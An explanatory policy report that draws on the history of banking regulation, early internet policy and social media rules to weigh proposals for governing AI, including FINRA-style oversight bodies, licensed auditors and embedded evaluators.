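Banking crises are expensive. After 2007 the United States spent 4.5% of a year's GDP repairing its banks, and over four years its output fell short of its earlier trend by a total of 30% of a year's GDP. The median shortfall is 32% in rich countries and 11% in poorer ones. Laeven and Valencia caution that other shocks caused part of these losses.

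### How the Basel standards spread without a treaty

If a bank lends out $100, with $92 from depositors and $8 from its owners, it can lose $8 before its depositors are in danger. The owners' $8 is the bank's capital. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Loans to companies counted in full and most mortgages at half, so $100 of those mortgages required $4 of capital.

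The committee has no legal power, and no parliament ratified the agreement. Each member promised to write the standard into its own rules. The United States and Britain had first agreed on a common standard, which gave Japan and others reason to fear that their banks would have trouble doing business in New York and London if they stayed out. More than a hundred countries, most with no seat on the committee, eventually adopted some version of the standard. Studies of many treaties have found that those on trade and finance work better than others. Access to markets may be one reason, since a country that ignores the standard can harm its own banks.

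Since 2012, teams of supervisors from other member countries have compared each member's written rules with the Basel text and published a grade. In 2014 they graded the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU faced no penalty. Members can also adopt agreed rules late. The American proposals of March 2026 would carry out revisions that the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, according to Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two*.

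Countries with large AI markets could spread a safety standard in a similar way, by admitting only companies that meet it. But they would first need a measure like the capital ratio, which supervisors in Tokyo and Frankfurt calculate in nearly the same way.

### Have the rules failed?

Congress adopted financial rules fairly quickly if one counts from the crash, taking four years after 1929 and less than two after Lehman's failure. It took longer if one counts from the first warning. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that regulates futures trading, suggested considering rules for private derivatives. More senior officials opposed her, and two years later Congress exempted these derivatives from regulation. The rules came only with Dodd-Frank, twelve years after her warning. Those twelve years are the better comparison for AI, because people hope to have AI rules before a disaster.

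Banks mostly obey the letter of the rules, but they move risk to where the rules are lighter. Before 2008, many held mortgage securities through separate companies that needed little capital. The rules also don't last. The 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking lasted 66 years, with growing gaps, and Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for stricter supervision lasted eight.

Whether finance passes the harm test depends on whose losses count. No depositor has lost insured money since the FDIC began. When regulators closed United Fidelity Bank in Evansville, Indiana, on 27 November 2026, another bank agreed to take over substantially all its deposits, according to ABA Banking Journal. In 1931, such a closure could have set off runs on nearby banks. People who defend the rules therefore compare today's crises with the panics that insurance has prevented.

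Critics answer that insured depositors stop caring what their bank does with the money, so banks take more risks. In a study of 61 countries between 1980 and 1997, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Insurance may both reduce panics among small savers and increase the bill for taxpayers. It also did little for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, where about 90% of deposits were above the insured limit, until the government decided to protect those deposits too.

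Somewhat stricter rules may not reduce the risk of a crisis. Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021), in *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, studied 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the probability of a crisis rose as regulation went from light to medium and fell as it went from medium to strict. Countries with strict rules differ from others in many ways, so this is weak evidence that the rules caused the difference. If they did, a government that loosens strict rules to a medium level could face the highest risk.

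Suppose a crisis costs 30% of a year's GDP and strict rules cut the yearly risk of one from 4% to 2%. The rules then save an average of 0.6% of GDP a year, and are worth having if they cost less than that in lost lending and growth. Bowman and Barr disagree about both the savings and the cost. The cost can be large. According to Dagher, the Bubble Act deeply affected England's economic development for a century.

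### Regulators and the firms they regulate

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, because a few companies gain a lot from a rule whose cost everyone else barely notices. Economists call this regulatory capture. There is good evidence that banks influence the rules. Deniz Igan and colleagues found that the lenders who lobbied most on mortgage issues before 2008 also made riskier loans, which later performed worse. Atif Mian and colleagues found that members of Congress who received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank rescue. But they also found that members with more defaulting homeowners in their districts were more likely to vote for help with mortgages, so voters had influence too. Dagher also cautions that proof of an industry's influence doesn't rule out other forces.

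Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal examiners by studying American banks that alternate between the two on a fixed schedule, so that both grade the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and they had fewer resources. A state that depends on AI companies for taxes might feel the same pressure, although so far American states have passed stricter AI laws than Congress has.

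### Financial models for AI

Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, compares today's largely unregulated AI industry to finance in the 1930s. But Congress was then responding to a collapse that voters had lived through, and AI has had nothing comparable. Most current proposals instead borrow a particular institution from finance.

The most prominent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokers must join and pay for. It writes rules and examines and fines its members, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI equivalent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models for tests of dangerous abilities up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as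 a condition of selling them in the United States. The White House was considering a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The objection is stronger for AI than for brokers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without customers noticing, but an AI body with five or six large members would depend on each of them for money and expertise. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, concludes from financial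 history that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

An AI version of FINRA would also face a legal obstacle. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the government had reviewed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by Kevin Frazier, a law professor, on whether such a body would be constitutional.

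A second model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to watch for risks that cross borders. In 2023 Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a similar board for AI. Such a board would be comparatively easy to create, because the Financial Stability Board cannot force any country to act. It relies on central banks and finance ministries that already have power at home, and few governments have an AI regulator with comparable power.

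Licensed auditors are the model closest to adoption, since New York legislators have proposed them and the White House accord relies on auditors that companies hire. But auditors may be too lenient when the companies they audit pay them. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Some of the best evidence on a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit law could copy all three features, though random assignment would be difficult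 with so few qualified auditors.

In October 2026 Anthropic borrowed a fourth arrangement from banking. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees, and it likened them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. METR had already reviewed whole companies, not just single models, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved what confidential information METR could disclose in that report.

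Unlike bank examiners, who must keep their findings secret, METR can publish its findings. But examiners can demand any record and order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can't order anything and needs Anthropic's agreement for access. Even working inside a bank doesn't guarantee that examiners will notice serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in London while dozens of federal examiners were working at the bank.

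Some researchers also propose that cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks must do to catch money launderers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that it is easier to check the few customers who rent computers for months to train a model than the huge number who send automated requests to a finished one.

All these institutions need something to measure, and bank supervisors can use decades of data on defaults to estimate how much capital a loan requires. The Council on Foreign Relations article finds no settled science for testing advanced AI. It adds that AI tests, unlike any FINRA examination so far, may produce findings that are national security secrets. Banking failures are also easier to correct than the theft of a dangerous AI model, which nobody can recall once thieves have copied it. A central bank can lend a failing bank money over a weekend, and legislators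 can rewrite the rules after each crisis.

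## The internet: deliberately light regulation

The American government decided to regulate the internet lightly before there was much of an industry to regulate, whereas Congress has tended to loosen banking rules after years without a crisis. Between 1996 and 2000, the government shielded websites from lawsuits over what their users wrote, left most privacy questions to companies, handed management of domain names to a private body and dropped most of its controls on encryption. People who want light rules for AI cite those years as proof that restraint works, while their opponents point to the fraud and loss of privacy that followed.

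### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled against Prodigy, an online service, over an anonymous message that accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy removed offensive posts, so the court treated it like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints. Four years earlier another court had cleared CompuServe, treating it like a bookshop because it did not review what it carried. A company could therefore protect itself by not moderating.

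Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its main provision bars anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. These protections don't cover federal crimes or copyright, and Congress narrowed them for sex trafficking in 2018. Section 230 overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

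Courts read the shield broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, somebody posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that he could not sue AOL, even though it had known about the advertisements. A few months earlier the Supreme Court had struck down the same act's bans on indecent material, but the shield remained in force.

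### The 1997 framework and ICANN

In December 1992 Al Gore, the vice-president-elect, wanted the federal government to build the new high-speed networks and pass them to industry later. By July 1997 the White House was crediting private companies with the internet's growth. Simon, in the *Wilson Quarterly*, calls this change "an extraordinary turnabout". The new policy was the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which 18 agencies drew up under Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton. According to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act.

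The Clinton White House's framework set out five principles. Private companies should lead, and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Any necessary laws should be simple and predictable. Regulators shouldn't assume that rules for telephones and broadcasting fit the internet, and the same principles should apply across borders. The White House warned that new regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". Clinton directed agencies to follow the principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). In 1998, Congress barred states from putting new taxes on internet access for three years. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

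The framework still left room for law. It acknowledged that many consumers were wary of buying online without predictable legal protection. It left privacy to self-regulation, with a promise to reconsider if that failed, and warned that the collection of children's data might require government action.

It also set up a working group on internet names. Computers find a website by looking up its name in a directory of numeric addresses. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, oversaw the top of that directory under a government contract, and one company sold most of the names. In 1998 the Commerce Department handed the system to a new non-profit corporation, ICANN, which governs by contract, so companies that sell names must follow its rules or lose the right to sell them. ICANN let in competing sellers in 1999, and prices soon fell from $35 a year to about $10. It also created a private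 process through which trademark owners can recover names from squatters, much as the framework had suggested.

ICANN is probably the best evidence that private governance can last, because the domain name directory it manages has kept working for 28 years. But for the first 18 of those years, the US Commerce Department kept the right to approve changes at the top of the directory. Every website also needs the directory, which gives ICANN's contracts a force that voluntary AI pledges lack.

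### The failed attempt to restrict encryption

The government did try to control encryption. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop funding for the research and then to limit its publication. In 1979 the agency began talks with universities, which led to an agreement on limited security reviews. Vermeer thinks the controls worked while the agreement held.

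Banks and shops needed encryption once they went online, but the law treated strong encryption as a munition. For most of the 1990s, companies could freely export products with keys of only about 40 bits. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys on sale to Americans were 2⁸⁸ times as hard to guess. The government offered to allow exports of stronger encryption if investigators could obtain a copy of the key, and even the 1997 framework promoted products that allowed this.

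Few customers wanted them. In 1996, a National Academies study concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Judges also began to treat computer code as protected speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, though determined users got it anyway, and that American companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The controls also weakened security long after they ended, because many programs still contained the weak export mode. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force browsers and websites to use it.

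### The case for success

The framework's prediction that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century was correct. American online retail sales were about $28 billion in 2000 and $1.2 trillion in 2024. Amazon and Google grew from start-ups into two of the world's largest companies. Anyone could build on the internet's technical standards without permission, because engineers published them openly. The World Wide Web Consortium, a private standards body, welcomed the framework's principles as close to its own (W3C, 1997). Vermeer calls the early internet a possible "best-case scenario" for governance led by the private sector.

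Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the boldest version of this argument in the committee's *We Must Do Both*. He says that the American and EU economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He credits technology and shale gas, and blames Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" of internet services.

The figures are about right at market exchange rates, but they don't show much about regulation. America's population has grown by about 30% since 1993 and the EU's by less than 10%, and after adjusting for local prices the two economies are still close in size. Europe didn't require prior approval either. Its main law on online business, from 2000, barred member states from requiring it and gave websites a liability shield, though a weaker one than Section 230. American start-ups also had more venture capital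 and a large market that shared one language. The American government had paid for the early internet and been one of its first big customers, so the success followed decades of public spending as well as light rules.

### The case for failure

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime, up from $17.8 million in 2001. Complaints grew about twentyfold and losses more than a thousandfold, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $360 to $20,700. People over 60 lost $7.7 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the total.

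These figures cover only what victims report to one office. Some of the early growth came from people learning that the office existed, but CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) points out that many victims still report nothing. Growing awareness is a less plausible explanation for the recent rise, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025.

It is less clear that light regulation caused the losses. Fraud was always illegal, and more than a third of the money went to fake cryptocurrency investments. The FBI attributes these largely to criminal gangs in Southeast Asia, which American rules for websites would not have reached. Critics of light regulation have a stronger case on software security. No federal law sets security standards for most software, and its makers usually use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for flaws.

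Critics also point to privacy breaches and monopoly power. In 2017 hackers stole the personal records of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit agency that most of them had never chosen to deal with. The framework predicted that "widespread competition and increased consumer choice" would define the new market, but in 2024 a federal judge found that Google, which handled about 90% of American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

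The two sides mostly judge light regulation by different tests. It did very well at preserving useful services, since it blocked hardly any. It did badly at preventing harm, at least for fraud and privacy. It also failed the adoption test, because governments deliberately adopted few rules. Compliance is hard to judge when there are so few rules to break, although Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a privacy order it had accepted in 2012.

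### Privacy rules in Europe and America

The EU had a data protection directive in 1995, but member states enforced it unevenly and fines were small. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. The GDPR requires a legal reason for any use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide sales. By January 2026 regulators had imposed about €7 billion in fines, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The largest was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023. Companies have appealed against many of the biggest fines, so much of the money remains unpaid.

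Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that half as many new ones arrived. Some of the lost apps may have relied on data they should never have had, but Janssen and colleagues still estimated a large loss to users. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising trackers, by 15% in the first week, but returned to the old level by the end of 2018. Meanwhile, the vendor market became more concentrated and Google gained share, so a law meant to restrain large data companies may have helped the largest one.

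The United States tried self-regulation for online privacy. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission found that only 20% of the websites it sampled even partly followed all four of its basic privacy practices, and it asked Congress for a law. A new chairman dropped the request the following year. The best chance since then came in July 2022, when a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. California's leaders objected that it would override their state's stronger law, and the bill never reached a vote of the full House. A similar bill failed in 2024. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, but Congress has never passed one.

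### State control in China

In 1996, two years after China first fully connected to the internet, its government required all international traffic to pass through channels it controlled. It has succeeded in controlling the internet, although Clinton joked in 2000 that this would be like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". According to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, a report for the American organisation Freedom House (Vesteinsson, 2026), the authorities block most large foreign platforms and have required users to register under their real names since at least 2012. Chinese technology companies still grew enormously, partly because the blocks kept out foreign rivals.

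China's controls came early, have lasted, and have mostly prevented organised dissent, as the government intended. They would pass the first three tests. Those tests measure success against the rulers' own aims, so a forecast based on this evidence that AI will be "governed well" might describe a world few people would want.

Other governments have copied parts of the Chinese approach. Vesteinsson reports that internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year in a row, with conditions worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in eight. The previous edition (Freedom House, 2025) found declines in 27 countries and gains in 17, but it covered 34 more countries, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Estonia, where the GDPR applies, was the freest country in 2026, which counts against the idea that binding rules for companies lead to censorship. The United States scored 73 out of 100.

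| Policy | Adoption | Compliance | Harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, US | No general privacy law | Few rules to break | High for fraud and privacy | Low |
| Encryption controls, US | Before the web existed | Determined users got around them; mostly gone by 2000 | Some spread slowed; security weakened | Lost sales |
| GDPR, EU | 2016 | Large fines, many appeals | Little clear improvement | Fewer apps, more concentration |
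| State control, China | Two years after connection | Mostly obeyed | Low by the government's own aims | Free expression |

### Binding rules after ten and twenty years

The share of alarms about the internet that lead to binding rules depends on which alarms one counts. Seven fairly clear ones in the United States and the EU give a rough base rate.

| Alarm | Binding rule | Years |
|---|---|---|
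| Children's data, US (1997) | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | 1 |
| Online copying, US (1995) | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | 3 |
| Junk email, US (1994) | CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | 9 |
| Privacy in general, EU (1997) | GDPR, 2016 | 19 |
| Insecure software, EU (1988) | Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | 36 |
| Privacy in general, US (1997) | None | 29 so far |
| Insecure software, US (1988) | None for most products | 38 so far |

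Rules came within ten years in three of the seven cases and within twenty in four, which gives probabilities of 44% and 56% under Laplace's rule. But the three quick laws were narrow, and film studios and record companies lobbied hard for the one on copying. A general AI safety law is closer to the other four cases, which called for broad duties on a whole industry. None of those four had rules within ten years and one did within twenty, which gives 17% and 33%.

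Even these figures depend on which dates are used. The two privacy alarms are dated from the 1997 framework, but an American government working group had published privacy principles in June 1995. If we count from then, the GDPR took almost 21 years, and the 33% falls to 17%. If we instead count Europe's 1995 directive as the response, the ten-year figure rises to 33%. The cases also overlap, since the same legislators and companies fought over most of these laws.

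### The light-regulation argument for AI

In September 2025 Cruz published an AI plan modelled on the Clinton years. Its first bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply to have federal rules waived or changed while they test products, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The 1990s had no such formal scheme, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes, though they did have self-regulation and liability shields. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports the plan. Cruz will lose his committee chair in January, when the Democrats take over the Senate.

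Supporters also want to override state laws. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios called the varying state rules "anti-innovation" and argued that they favour big companies, which can afford to comply (Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025)). The market concentration that followed the GDPR gives that argument some support.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law on fraud, contracts and negligence can already handle AI, and that special statutes entrench large companies and quickly go out of date. The internet is an awkward example for this view because Section 230 was itself a special statute, which stopped courts from applying ordinary defamation law to websites. Section 230 probably doesn't protect what a chatbot writes, since it covers only information from someone else. Giving AI companies the legal position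 that websites had in 1997 would therefore take a new law.

Opponents answer that the companies haven't earned such trust. A critic quoted by Common Dreams said the SANDBOX Act removes "much-needed oversight" while large technology companies hide the risks of advanced AI. An article in Lawfare suggests that direct constraints on AI companies might increase public trust and so speed up adoption. The 1997 framework made a similar point about wary online shoppers.

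Recent bills would still override state law but are less hands-off. In June 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). The tax ban of 1998 is a reason to doubt that a three-year override would end on schedule.

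Congress may find it easier to override a state law before it takes effect. It overrode most state laws on junk email in December 2003, two weeks before a much stricter California law was due to take effect. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 would have replaced a California law that was already in force, and both failed. California's AI law has been in force since January 2026, so the AI bills look more like the privacy bills than the junk email one.

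## Social media: late rules and disputed harm

Social media companies grew under the light rules the American government chose for the internet, and legislators now cite the result as a mistake they must not repeat with AI. In early 2023 it was only a slight exaggeration to call the industry almost unregulated. By the end of 2026 Europe, Britain and Australia were enforcing broad laws, and American juries had found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, three times. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, whom many of the new rules are meant to protect.

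### From the first alarms to the first laws

Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006 and passed 500 million users in July 2010. By 2011 about half of American adults used a social network, up from 5% in 2005, according to the Pew Research Center.

Officials worried about social media before most people had joined. In July 2006 the US House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries restrict children's access to social networks, because of fears about sexual predators, but the Senate never passed it. In Britain, the psychologist Tanya Byron called for voluntary codes in a 2008 government review. The European Commission persuaded Facebook, MySpace and others to sign voluntary safety principles in 2009, and Australia's parliament set up a committee on the subject in 2010.

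| Place | First alarm | First narrow rule | Delay | First broad law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | 2021 | 11 years |
| EU | 2009 | 2018 | 9 years | 2022 | 13 years |
| UK | 2008 | 2020 | 12 years | 2023 | 15 years |
| US | 2006 | 2025 | 19 years | None | 20 years so far |

Australia's narrow rule dealt with online bullying of children, and the European and British ones covered video-sharing sites. The American one, the Take It Down Act, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. The table leaves out the 2018 exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, which Congress aimed mainly at classified-advertising sites. If we count from mass adoption in 2010 instead, the broad laws took 11 to 13 years, and the United States has gone 16 years without one.

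It seems fairer to measure the delays from the worries of 2006 to 2010, because those were about children's safety, which is still the main subject of the new rules. The delays would be shorter, at four years for the EU and five for Britain, if measured from the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when newspapers revealed that a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

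### Enforcement in Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess each year what risks they create, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, partly for keeping researchers away from public data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

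The Commission has since opened many more cases. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a €200 million fine for the shopping site Temu, whose risk assessment relied on general facts about online shopping. In preliminary findings, the Commission also objected to endless feeds and autoplay video on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. It called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". The European Commission (2026) reports that it issued another preliminary finding against TikTok in November.

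These cases move slowly. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta that cover scam advertisements, and it announced a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of such advertisements had generated billions of views, and that the risk had hardly changed across Meta's first four annual assessments. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta, which is more than 80 times X's fine.

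Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but its main duties began only in 2025. It allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the regulator Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Ofcom had started with small, risky services, most of them based abroad, and it cannot ask a court to block a site just because the owner hasn't paid. It expects fines to be easier to collect from large companies with British assets.

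A company may change its service but still refuse to pay a fine, so unpaid fines don't always mean that a law has failed. In September, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, mostly for having no age checks, and the provider introduced them (Ofcom, 2026). X has begun sending quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026).

Australia went furthest. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million accounts, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia’s social media ban* (2026). Many children probably had several accounts or opened new ones, so this figure does not establish near-total compliance, even though Australia has only about 1.3 million people aged 12 to 15.

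Surveys of teenagers suggest that the ban has had much less effect. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a study that found 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 still using social media six months into the ban. In a smaller survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. A survey this small could miss a modest fall in use, but it is unlikely to miss the large one that lawmakers wanted.

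The Australian government defends the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is reasonable, because a law that many teenagers break can still change what parents and companies treat as normal, but that change might take years to show up. Other countries acted before the results were known. Denmark's government announced plans for a minimum age of 15 a month before the Australian ban began, and France's National Assembly voted for the same age seven weeks after it began.

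### American trials in place of a federal law

In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. The House never voted on it. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and civil liberties groups feared that platforms would remove lawful posts to protect themselves. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but it has stalled again. States passed their own laws, but federal judges blocked several of them as limits on free speech.

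Lawyers then took companies before juries, avoiding Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post, by suing over how the companies design and describe their products. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). A judge later added $567 million and required measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

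The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was only $6 million, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. The trial judge upheld the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed in July. The next Los Angeles trial never took place because Meta and then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled during jury selection (for Snap's settlement, see Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

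The largest settlement came on 26 August, a week into a federal trial. Meta agreed to pay a total of up to $17.1 billion to nearly every state, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). That is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts at $201 billion. If the court approves the deal, it will limit children to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and block their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check the changes for five years.

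Under one clause of the agreement, if Meta's rivals Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit becomes one hour a day on each platform and lasts ten years instead of five. AI companies that would slow down only if their competitors did the same could sign a similar agreement.

New Mexico was not part of the states' settlement and did better alone. In a separate case, a jury found in September that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about privacy, hate speech and other matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported the penalty, nearly $12,000 for each resident of the state. An appeal court may well reduce a sum so far out of line with the other awards.

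### Why people call it a failure

Critics usually begin by pointing out that platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August that the company had put profit ahead of safety and tracked how often and how long people used its products. Reuters provided a more direct example in November 2025, when it described internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Even if the true figure were a third as large, removing those advertisements would have cost the company billions.

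Some of that revenue paid for lobbying. Meta reported spending about $24 million to lobby the federal government in 2024, more than almost any other company.

Outsiders also had little data they could use to challenge the companies. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published Meta's internal research, in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This is weak evidence of harm because the girls were judging the cause themselves, but nobody outside Meta could have run a better study on the same users. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow popular posts.

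By the time the harm was visible, people found it hard to leave. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, yet they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980, writing that a technology is easy to change while it is new but hard to change by the time people know what needs changing.

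The harm is hard to dispute in some places. In 2018, United Nations investigators found that Facebook had helped spread hatred in Myanmar before and during the army's killings of the Rohingya minority, and the company admitted it had not done enough to stop this.

### How much does social media harm teenagers?

The share of American high-school girls who told a federal survey that they felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in a review for *Nature* that the research does not support this, and that distressed teenagers may simply use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health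 at the population level.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski produced the best-known evidence for a small effect. In 2019 they analysed surveys of about 355,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that the analysis combined television with Instagram and boys with girls. When they looked only at social media use among girls, they found a correlation of about 0.2.

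Suppose we divide girls into equal halves, once by how much they use social media and once by their mental health. If the correlation between the two divisions were 0.2, 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users would be in the half with worse mental health. At a correlation of 0.06, those figures would be 53% and 47%. We can't infer from either correlation whether social media harms girls' mental health.

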